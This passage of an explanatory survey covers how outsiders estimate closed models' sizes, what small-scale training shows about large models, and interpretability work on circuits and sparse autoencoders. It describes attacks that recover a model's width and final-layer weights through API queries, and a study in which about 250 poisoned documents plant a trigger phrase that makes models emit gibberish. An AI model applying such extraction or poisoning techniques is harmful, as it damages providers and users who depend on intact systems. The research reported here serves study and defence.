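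Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also depends on his starting figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI has not published. Outsiders also don't know a company's profit margins, which chips it uses, how many requests it processes together or the precision at which it stores the weights.

Architecture affects speed too. Epoch AI measured how long several models took to begin answering prompts of different lengths. According to its fitted curves, adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt of 100,000 delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.14 seconds and Claude Opus 5 by 0.22 seconds. Adding them to a prompt of a million tokens delayed Sol by 0.32 seconds and Opus still by 0.22. The likely explanation is that the Claude models do far less comparing of every token with every other, though the measurements for Opus were noisy. Judging size by these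 delays would make Opus seem larger than Sol at 100,000 tokens but smaller at a million.

### Estimating size from stored facts

Another approach estimates a model's size from the facts it has stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes asking new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o's answer correctly identified the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer listed nineteen real ones. A model can't work out such names by reasoning, so it must have stored them.

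Storing facts takes parameters, so the facts a model can recall set a minimum for its size, though it may be larger than they require. If a museum could have opened in any year between 1500 and 2025, recording the right year takes about nine bits, because nine yes-or-no choices can distinguish 512 possibilities. Li cites measurements suggesting that language models store about 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At those rates, storing a million such years would take between 2.5 million and 4.5 million parameters.

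Nobody can list every fact a large model has stored, so Li tested a sample with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of difficulty. Some came from GPT-5, which could supply easy questions but few hard ones. Most of the rest required the model to give either a fact from Wikidata, a public database, such as the year a museum was founded, or a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work.

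Six models of increasing size determined the tiers, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question went into the fourth tier if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not. The hardest tier contained questions that none of the six could answer.

Li then compared the scores of 89 open-weight models with their known sizes. In the first version of the study, the best-fitting line was

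score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

He ran the formula backwards to estimate a closed model's size from its score. This gave 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6, and the figures spread quickly on social media. But the estimates are very sensitive to the score. A tenfold increase in size adds only about 15 percentage points, so an extra four or five points double the estimate.

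### Two errors and a much smaller GPT-5.5

Two outside researchers reran Li's code and found a scoring step that contradicted the paper. The first version subtracted a point for every wrong answer, to discourage guessing. Suppose a small model answers 10 questions in a hard tier correctly, gets 150 wrong and declines the other 40. Its score for the tier should be (10 − 150) ÷ 200, or −70%. According to the paper, negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero.

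Replacing negative scores with zero mattered most for small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer. It raised their scores and flattened the line relating score to size. On a flatter line, a closed model's high score corresponds to a much larger size.

About 9% of the questions were also faulty. A quarter of those about computer scientists used a name shared by at least two well-cited researchers. One question about the highest peak in Bangladesh had an answer that newer surveys had overturned.

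The two researchers removed the faulty questions they could identify and restored the negative scores. They estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The table gives sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Published size | First version | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
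| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 4,042 | 1,132 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 9,659 | 1,458 |

The corrected method did better on Kimi K2.5, which the first version had estimated at three times its real size, but it was still off by a third. It also fitted the open-weight models less closely overall. The researchers took the drop in GPT-5.5's estimated size, from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, as evidence that the method was unreliable, and did not believe they had found the true size.

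The author accepted the criticism. He said he had produced the paper, code and website with AI agents in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them. He then recalculated the results using different scoring rules and different sets of open-weight models, and got estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that no single figure was justified and that he should have reported a range.

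In the revised paper, Li removed the disputed scoring step by dropping the penalty for wrong answers, excluded 89 faulty questions and calibrated the method on 93 open-weight models. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. However, only two of the calibration models had a trillion parameters or more, so estimates for the largest closed models rely on extrapolating beyond most of the evidence.

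Some of the remaining errors in the size estimates come from factors unrelated to size. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. Judged by score alone, the older model would appear more than twenty times as large. Turning on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning mode raised its score by 17.3 points, equivalent to a twelvefold increase in estimated size, although the weights are the same.

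The formula can also overestimate a model's size. It put Nemotron-70B, an NVIDIA model with 70 billion parameters, at about 490 billion. The facts a model stores do set a minimum size in principle, but this test's estimate is not a guaranteed minimum.

The two methods can be roughly compared on GPT-4o. Its score in the revised study corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, with a range from 120 billion to 1.2 trillion, which includes Erdil's estimate of 200 billion based on speed and price. The methods disagree more about GPT-4o's size relative to GPT-4. Speed and price suggested an eighth, while the difference in the models' scores suggests nearly two-thirds.

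### What survived the re-analysis

Two of the study's findings held up better than its estimates for individual models. The first is that a mixture-of-experts model's score tracks its total parameters more closely than its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token. In the revised data, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in these models' scores, and active parameters explain 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, including those a given token doesn't use. The outside researchers confirmed the pattern but thought the percentages exaggerated it, because most of the models had similar active counts. In the first version, the typical error in predicting a model's size was 1.49-fold with total parameters and 1.69-fold with active ones.

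Li also found that newer models don't store more facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. If the densing law applied to these questions, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The outside researchers found no improvement either, even when they compared models only within the same company or family.

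By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test made up of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month among models of the same size. A test of obscure facts is therefore a better guide to size than an ordinary exam, though it is too imprecise to establish how large GPT-5.5 is.

Li also used wrong answers to look for models that share weights. When models from different companies both got an obscure question wrong, they almost never gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they are the same network run in different ways. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 rarely matched, so the newer model may have come from a separate training run. These comparisons use a few dozen questions or fewer, and OpenAI has not published the information needed to check them.

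### Recovering the architecture through the API

Other researchers have tried to work out parts of a model's design from the numbers that an API returns with the text.

A language model's last step turns a list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width, so the scores can't vary freely. Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens. If one prompt gives the scores (1, 0, 2, 1, 3) and another gives (0, 1, 1, 2, 0), every further prompt must give a combination of those two lists, such as (2, 1, 5, 4, 6), which is twice the first plus the second. An outsider who collects scores for enough prompts can therefore find the width by counting how many score lists are independent of one another.

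*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how two groups, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, used this principle in 2024. The APIs of the time didn't return scores for the whole vocabulary, but they let users raise or lower the score of any chosen token, which was enough to recover the missing scores. For example, if lowering one token's score by 1 raises the most likely token's probability from 50% to 51%, the lowered token must have had a probability of about 3.1%. By repeating this for every token and many prompts, the researchers could determine a model's width. Carlini's group could also recover the weights of the final layer, apart from an unknown rotation.

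Width alone doesn't give the parameter count. A standard transformer as wide as GPT-3 would have about 174 billion parameters with 96 layers but 87 billion with 48.

Most providers have since restricted these functions, perhaps because of the 2024 results. Many APIs now return only the probability of the token the model produced, and don't let users adjust scores. Ellis and colleagues designed a method called NightVision to work under these restrictions. It sends the model thousands of strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, that make it spread probability over many possible next tokens. The researchers run each prompt many times and collect probabilities for a set of tokens that appear in response to many different prompts. They can then estimate the model's width from those tokens alone.

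To estimate the number of layers, NightVision measures how long the model takes to start answering long prompts. It assumes that

time ≈ fixed delay + constant × layers × width × (prompt length)²

The researchers fit the delay and the constant to open-weight models, then solve for the number of layers in the target model. They calculate its parameter count by assuming it has the proportions of a typical transformer.

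The team tested the method on 32 open-weight models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The method's estimates of width were off by 23% on average, and exactly right for four models. With the true width supplied, its estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with more than 3 billion parameters. For smaller models, the error was often more than 100%.

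NightVision is also expensive. Estimating the width took a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. It needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method. The timing measurements need only about 10 million tokens, but they rely on a good estimate of the width.

None of the test models was close in size to the leading closed models, and the timing formula may not apply to some of the closed ones. Ellis and colleagues found that models in the Qwen 3.5 family didn't follow the same line as the others. Epoch AI notes that only a quarter of Qwen 3.5's attention layers use full attention, in which the work grows with the square of the prompt length. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time before an answer rose almost in a straight line with prompt length, so a formula based on the square of the length could badly misjudge its depth.

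## 2022 to 2026: what outsiders can train themselves, and what small models show about large ones

People who train a model themselves don't have to estimate its size. One person can now train a small language model for less than $50, but a leading open-weight model still takes thousands of chips and months of work. Most academic researchers work at a scale much closer to the first, so they often study small models and hope the results apply to large ones.

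### A chatbot for $48

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published nanochat, a small codebase that covers every stage of making a language model, from building the tokenizer to chatting with the result in a web browser. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the first version trained a model with about 561 million parameters in four hours on eight rented NVIDIA H100 chips, for about $100. The documentation lists the training compute as about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The rule of six gives nearly the same figure if the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 11 billion tokens.

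That first model was slightly weaker than GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Matching GPT-2 took about 12 hours and cost nearly $300. Karpathy then began to record how quickly eight H100s could train a model that beats GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. The costs below are based on a rental price of $24 an hour for all eight chips.

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
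| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | 24-layer starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 26 layers, less precise arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Larger batches |
| 4 March | 2.02 | $48 | Different training text |

RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects, lists a later record of 1.65 hours from 14 March, which would cost about $40.

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, credits the fall in cost since then to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. The table shows that switching to a different collection of training text cut the time by about a quarter.

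The resulting model can hold a simple conversation and write stories and poems, but Karpathy compares talking to it to talking to a kindergartener. Someone who asks it "Who am I?" will probably get an invented answer.

More money buys a noticeably better model. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes writing the code in the evenings and testing it on a consumer graphics card. He then rented eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips for 43 hours to train a 3.8-billion-parameter model on 65 billion tokens. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2. By the rule of six, training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly forty times as much as nanochat's.

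### Estimating the compute behind Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released its weights on 29 October. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.05 trillion parameters, and each token passes through a shared expert and four of 128 others. Reports differ on how many parameters are active for each token. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that the count is 49 billion without the embedding and output layers and 52 billion with them.

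Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) rounds this to 4,000 and reports that training took roughly two months. These figures are enough to estimate the training compute by the hardware method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time and speed.

Two months is about 5.3 million seconds. The speed is the uncertain part. Vergnes's figures imply that each of his B200s, which belong to the same generation, averaged about 1,200 trillion operations a second. Thousands of chips usually run less efficiently than eight, because they spend more time waiting for data from one another. If Mistral's chips averaged two-thirds of that speed, then

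3,800 × 5.3 million × 800 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, the same number as Mistral's model, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens using about 10²⁵ FLOP. If Mistral used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have trained its model on about 54 trillion tokens. The true figure for Mistral's model may therefore be nearer 10²⁵ FLOP, though Vergnes's full speed would put it at 2.4 × 10²⁵.

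Mistral Large 4 thus used about 400,000 times as much training compute as nanochat (plausible range 250,000 to 600,000). At the $2.90 per chip-hour that Vergnes paid, two months on 3,800 chips would cost about $16 million. That excludes salaries, failed experiments and the three further weeks of reinforcement learning Mistral did between the preview and the release.

Running the model takes far less hardware than training it. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four B200s, about a thousandth of the number of chips used to train it. Many university groups could therefore run and examine a model that they could not have trained.

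### What universities can afford

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked language researchers in universities and companies how many graphics processors they could use. Of the 229 who answered, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen had more than 100 each and accounted for 86% of the roughly 11,200 processors reported. The survey is now three years old, and some colleagues may have counted the same shared processors, but the inequality is too large for double counting to explain easily.

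Universities also have shared clusters. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, puts a typical one at a few hundred data-centre chips. Researchers receive an allowance of hours and submit their jobs to a queue.

Suppose an H100 averages 400 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. A research group with eight of them could perform about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days, roughly a tenth of GPT-3's training compute. A cluster of 300 could match GPT-3's training compute in a month if it ran nothing else, but would need more than four years to match Mistral Large 4's.

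Longer training runs and better software help outsiders train smaller models with fewer chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) found that four chips could train a billion-parameter model in 18 days. The model's original developers had used 64 chips for three days, which is more than twice the total chip time.

### Fully open models

Some institutes and public bodies train much larger models and publish nearly everything about how they did it. A fully open release includes the weights, the training code, the training text or the means to rebuild it, and usually copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can then check whether the training text contained a particular passage, or find out when the model learned a particular skill.

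In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips of a public supercomputer. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released Olmo 3. Its larger version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens.

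| Model | Parameters | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| nanochat, first version | 561 million | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Vergnes's model | 3.8 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion (49 billion active) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | not published | 5 × 10²⁶ |

By these estimates, Apertus took more than a third as much compute to train as Mistral Large 4 and about an eightieth as much as Grok 4. Public money can therefore pay for training at close to the scale of a smaller commercial developer such as Mistral.

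Published code and data let outsiders see how a model was trained, but repeating the training still takes a lot of computing power. The 300 H100s in the earlier example would need about 20 months to repeat the Apertus run once. To learn the effect of one change to the training data, a researcher would have to repeat the run with that change, preferably several times, because the results also vary by chance.

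### Approximating an experiment that nobody can afford

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding mathematics text to the training data improves a model's reasoning. The ideal experiment trains the model with the extra text and without it, and keeps everything else the same:

effect = average score with the change − average score without it

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a change in this way for one particular training recipe, meaning everything the developer controls, including the architecture, data and random starting values. At the largest scale, even developers can usually afford only one run, so they and outside researchers use cheaper substitutes. They experiment on smaller models, compare models that others have already trained, or look for natural comparisons within a single run. König and colleagues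 argue that every way of saving compute relies on an assumption that can invalidate the result if it is wrong, and that researchers often leave this assumption unstated.

### Experiments on smaller models

A proxy model is a smaller model that researchers train in place of a large one to draw conclusions about the large one. They can train many proxies and change one thing at a time, so they can be fairly sure what caused a difference. But they have to assume the same change would have the same effect in the large model, or that the effect varies predictably with size. For example, the best learning rate usually falls as models grow, and a scaling law can describe the decline.

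This has worked very well for predicting loss. Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek, cited by König and colleagues, accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. If training the large model cost $1 million, a proxy would cost $1,000.

Predictions about large models based on small ones are much less reliable when the training data or settings also change. Several teams have found that a scaling law holds only while the mixture of training text stays the same. Another team found that small proxy models were no longer a reliable guide to which data to select once other training settings changed. A university group may therefore be unable to apply a company's published scaling law to its own data.

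Results from a small model can fail to carry over even to a modestly larger one. nanochat's width is 64 times its number of layers, so the formula 12 × layers × width² gives 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, for the 12-layer version that Karpathy uses for quick tests, and 680 million, eight times as many, for the 24-layer one. He found that many ideas that worked in the small version also worked in larger ones, but not all. After tuning one optimizer setting for a 20-layer model, he concluded that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer" and advised checking at the intended size. A frontier model is usually far more than eight times the size of its proxy.

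Researchers can't tell from the proxies alone whether the extrapolation will hold. Someone has to train a larger model and compare. A proxy too small to have an emergent ability is also no use for studying it.

### Changing something cheaper

Researchers can instead keep the large model and replace the expensive part of the experiment. For example, they might want to know how easily an attacker could discover that a private document was in the training data. The direct test is to add documents to the pretraining data and train the model again. Many studies instead fine-tune the finished model on the documents for several passes.

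According to König and colleagues, using fine-tuning to estimate leakage from pretraining tends to exaggerate the leakage. Each further pass over a document makes it easier to detect, whereas a model that sees a document once, early in pretraining, typically forgets it quickly. The experiment correctly measures the effect of fine-tuning, but a developer who applied the result to pretraining could accept a less capable model in return for unnecessary protection.

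The size of the error depends on how often the model sees a document during pretraining. Pretraining data often contain repeated text, and GPT-3 went through Wikipedia about three times, so the fine-tuning test is less misleading for widely copied passages than for a private letter that appears once. Overestimating leakage is the safer mistake if the aim is to protect people, but it makes the test a poor basis for deciding how much performance to give up for that protection.

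Running a full benchmark on many models is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the full score from a small subset of the questions. König and colleagues report that these predictions fail for the best-performing models, so anyone using them to choose a model could overlook the best one.

### Comparing models that already exist

Researchers can also avoid training models by looking for patterns in the published sizes, training compute and test scores of existing ones. Because others have already spent millions of dollars on training, researchers can study much larger models than they could train themselves.

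Comparing existing models can isolate the effect of one feature only if the models are otherwise comparable. Suppose the older models in a sample use one architecture, the newer ones use another, and the newer ones score 20 points higher. If developers also added more exam-style questions to the newer models' training data, researchers can't tell from the sample how much of the gain came from the architecture. They could adjust for the data if they knew what was in it, but developers seldom publish the full mixture, even for open-weight models.

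König and colleagues consider this a real problem for studies that find newer models need much less compute for the same score. They cite Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who fine-tuned existing models on data relevant to the test so that all of them had practised for it. The results suggested that such practice was an important reason the newer models seemed more efficient. But fine-tuning again changed what the test measured, from what the models had learned in pretraining to how well they could adapt to the test.

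The densing law has the same weakness, because it comes from comparing models of different ages.

Fully documented large models are also scarce. Combining model families gives a bigger sample, but a change that helps one family may do nothing for another, in which case the average effect is accurate for neither. Observational methods are therefore better suited to forecasting scores than to working out what a developer should change. The forecasts Kearns tested needed only a stable relationship between benchmarks, whatever its cause.

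### Comparisons within one training run

Researchers can measure memorization within a single training run by comparing the model's loss on documents it trained on with its loss on similar documents left out of its training data. For example, if the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.4 on the first group and from 3.0 to 2.7 on the second, the 0.3 drop that both share reflects general improvement. The extra 0.3 drop in the first group is the estimated effect of training on those particular documents.

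The two groups must start out alike, or at least improve at the same rate without the training. König and colleagues describe how Lesci and colleagues avoided this requirement when studying how having a single token for a piece of a word affects a model. A tokenizer's vocabulary includes the most common pieces and stops at an arbitrary point. Pieces just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally common, so comparing them comes close to a randomized experiment.

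A harder problem is that every document changes the same parameters. Training the model on one report of an election may also make it better at predicting another report that researchers have set aside for comparison. The difference between the two would then understate the effect. König and colleagues call this interference and say it has received little discussion.

Developers can get stronger evidence by planting test documents, called canaries, in the training data. Suppose a developer tosses a coin for each of 1,000 canaries to decide whether to include it, and an auditor then guesses from the model's behaviour which ones were included. If nothing leaks, the auditor should get about 500 right, give or take 16. A score of 600 would be almost impossible by luck. One such method lowered the model's accuracy by up to 5%, while another, which adds random noise, had a negligible effect. Interference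 can still complicate the result. Only someone who controls the training run can plant canaries, so outsiders can't test a finished model this way, whether it is closed or open-weight.

Influence functions, by contrast, can be applied after training. They estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were removed, by calculating the effect of giving that example slightly less weight. The estimates are accurate for simple statistical models such as linear regression, but the assumptions behind them fail for frontier models.

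*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* is a conceptual paper and doesn't measure how often each strategy gives a wrong answer. It recommends trying several strategies separately and checking whether they agree. But a single study that combines two strategies, for example by using a proxy to fill in missing data about published models, has the weaknesses of both.

### Where small and large models behave differently

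Large models are more likely than small ones to follow examples that contradict what they have learned. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the prompt, so that favourable film reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, while large ones followed the examples, so their accuracy against the true labels fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. Models trained to follow instructions relied more on the usual meanings than models without that training.

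*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the finding for small models. It tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, and none of them learned to use the swapped meanings correctly. The study included no larger models, so it doesn't show whether today's large models still follow examples with swapped meanings, or at what size models start to do so. Safety researchers who test only a small model could underestimate how far a misleading prompt can steer a large one.

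Larger models also memorize more of their training data. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginnings of passages they had been trained on and checked whether the models continued the passages word for word. In one family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the share of passages reproduced rose by about 19 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. Testing a small model in place of a large one would therefore underestimate how much private data the large one leaks. Using fine-tuning in place of pretraining would overestimate the leakage, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

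Large models can memorize a great deal of text, but size is only part of the explanation. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of particular books Meta's models could reproduce. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to have at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage, compared with about 4% for the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. The two models are nearly the same size, but Meta trained the newer one on about ten times as much text, which may have included more copies of the book or quotations from it.

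Small models can also behave like large ones where researchers expect a difference. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data poisoned so that a certain phrase would make them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Many had assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt more of a larger model's training data. A test on a small model would have given the right answer for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but whether 250 documents would be enough for a model the size of Mistral Large 4 is still unknown.

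## 2021 to 2026: how far a large network can be understood from its weights

Apertus comes with its weights, training code and training text, but nobody can fully explain how it arrives at a particular answer. The same is true of other large networks, even for the people who trained them. OpenAI's silence about the size of GPT-4 is a different problem, because the company could end it by publishing the number.

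Anyone can print all 101,770 parameters of the digit classifier and, with enough time and a calculator, work out by hand how it processes one picture. But hardly any of those numbers means anything by itself, and the calculation doesn't come with an explanation in terms people use, such as "this stroke curves to the left". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to provide that explanation, using a network's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes between its input and its output).

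### What a downloaded model includes

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's permission, keep the same version indefinitely and train it further. They can also record the activations at any layer, change them and see how the output changes. Users of an API can do none of this, and most interpretability experiments depend on access to the activations.

The weights leave out the model's history, including the training text, the code that filtered it, the rewards used in reinforcement learning and the copies of the model saved during training.

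These gaps are behind a long argument over the term "open source". For ordinary software, the source is the code that programmers write, and anyone who has it can rebuild the program. The European Open Source AI Index describes a disagreement over what counts as the source of a language model. Some people say it is the training code, while others say the training data are just as essential. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition for software, published one for AI in October 2024 to settle the matter, though OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* acknowledges that people still understand openness in AI inconsistently. The AI definition doesn't require the training data, but it does require the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

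Few well-known models meet even that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the description of the data that OSI asks for. Confusingly, it prints this result beside ten criteria from OSI's older software definition, which doesn't mention training data. The finding applies only to those sixteen releases, and some developers do publish their data and code, as with Apertus and Olmo 3. Most models that companies advertise as open are more accurately called "open-weight".

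Having the weights also doesn't help much if you can't afford to run them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Even at four bits each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that open models are so large that most academic laboratories can't afford the necessary experiments.

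### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are also somewhat behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, open models had reached a given score on its index an average of four months after closed models. The difference in score was about 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla got nearly the same answer from METR's data on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one. For closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months, so

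lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

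*How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. If open models gain more from leaked questions and from tuning to well-known tests, the private benchmarks give the fairer estimate. All these comparisons cover only released models, so open models could be further behind the ones that leading companies use internally.

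A lag of this size matters less for understanding networks than it might seem. Anthropic published its most detailed study of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after releasing the model, even though it had the weights from the start.

### A circuit traced by hand

The attention part of a transformer layer has several heads, each with its own weights that determine what information it copies from one token to another. GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, has 124 million parameters and 144 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which of these heads the model uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right answer, "Mary".

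The team ran the model on such a sentence and on versions with the names changed. They copied the output of a single head from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". They then worked backwards from the heads that mattered most and inferred a procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to keep later heads from attending to "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

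The circuit contains 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of all other heads with average values, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. The result is good, but it covers only one sentence pattern, and the team left the feed-forward parts running without explaining most of what they did. Unexpectedly, when the team switched off the main copying heads, others that had been doing very little took over the copying. An experimenter who disables one part and sees no effect may therefore wrongly conclude that the part does nothing.

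In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the same approach on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how the model gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The techniques still worked at more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, and the team found a small group of heads that pass the correct letter to the output. Some of these heads seemed to track an option's place in the list, such as "the third item".

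This explanation worked when the answers were labelled A to D, but it accounted for only part of what the heads did when the researchers used random letters as labels. They didn't try to explain how Chinchilla determined which answer was right. The study shows that the method can run on a large model, but the tasks differed too much from those used with GPT-2 to show how much of the difficulty came from size.

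### Millions of features

Heads are a convenient unit for tracing a circuit, but individual neurons in the feed-forward parts are not, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, instead of giving each concept its own neuron, and represents more concepts than the space has dimensions.

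GPT-3's internal vectors have 12,288 dimensions, so at most 12,288 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. But two random directions in that space are typically about half a degree from perpendicular. A model can therefore use far more than 12,288 directions with little interference, as long as few of them are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate these directions again. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few that are not. Training reduces

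loss = reconstruction error + penalty × total feature activity

The penalty keeps most features at zero. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

Until 2024, this method had worked mainly on small models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, whose parameter count the company withheld. They trained three autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded strongly almost only to the Golden Gate Bridge, in pictures as well as text, although the autoencoder had learned from text alone. Other features corresponded to flattery, deception and security flaws in code, and changing a feature's strength changed the model's behaviour to match.

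Each autoencoder reproduced at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations with fewer than 300 features active on a typical token, leaving up to about a third of the variance unexplained. Larger sets of features brought diminishing returns. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest set never became active, compared with 65% in the largest. As a result, the largest set had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many working ones.

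A list of features also doesn't show how the model uses them. Templeton and colleagues warned that a feature for lying shows only that the model represents the idea of lying, which any model needs in order to discuss novels or fraud trials.

Outsiders have since extracted features from open-weight models of known size. Goodfire, an interpretability company, first did so for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, as it describes in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company then recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, over 3 billion tokens of text. The recordings filled about 33 terabytes after compression. Eight graphics processors could handle 14,000 tokens a second, so eighty could finish in about six hours. At $3 per processor-hour, that would cost around $1,400, excluding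 storage, training the autoencoder and the engineers' work to modify the software.

A well-funded university group could afford that. Goodfire used the resulting features to change the model's written reasoning as it worked, which shows that the features affect the model's behaviour. However, Goodfire gives no figure for how much of the model they explain.

### Following one answer through the model

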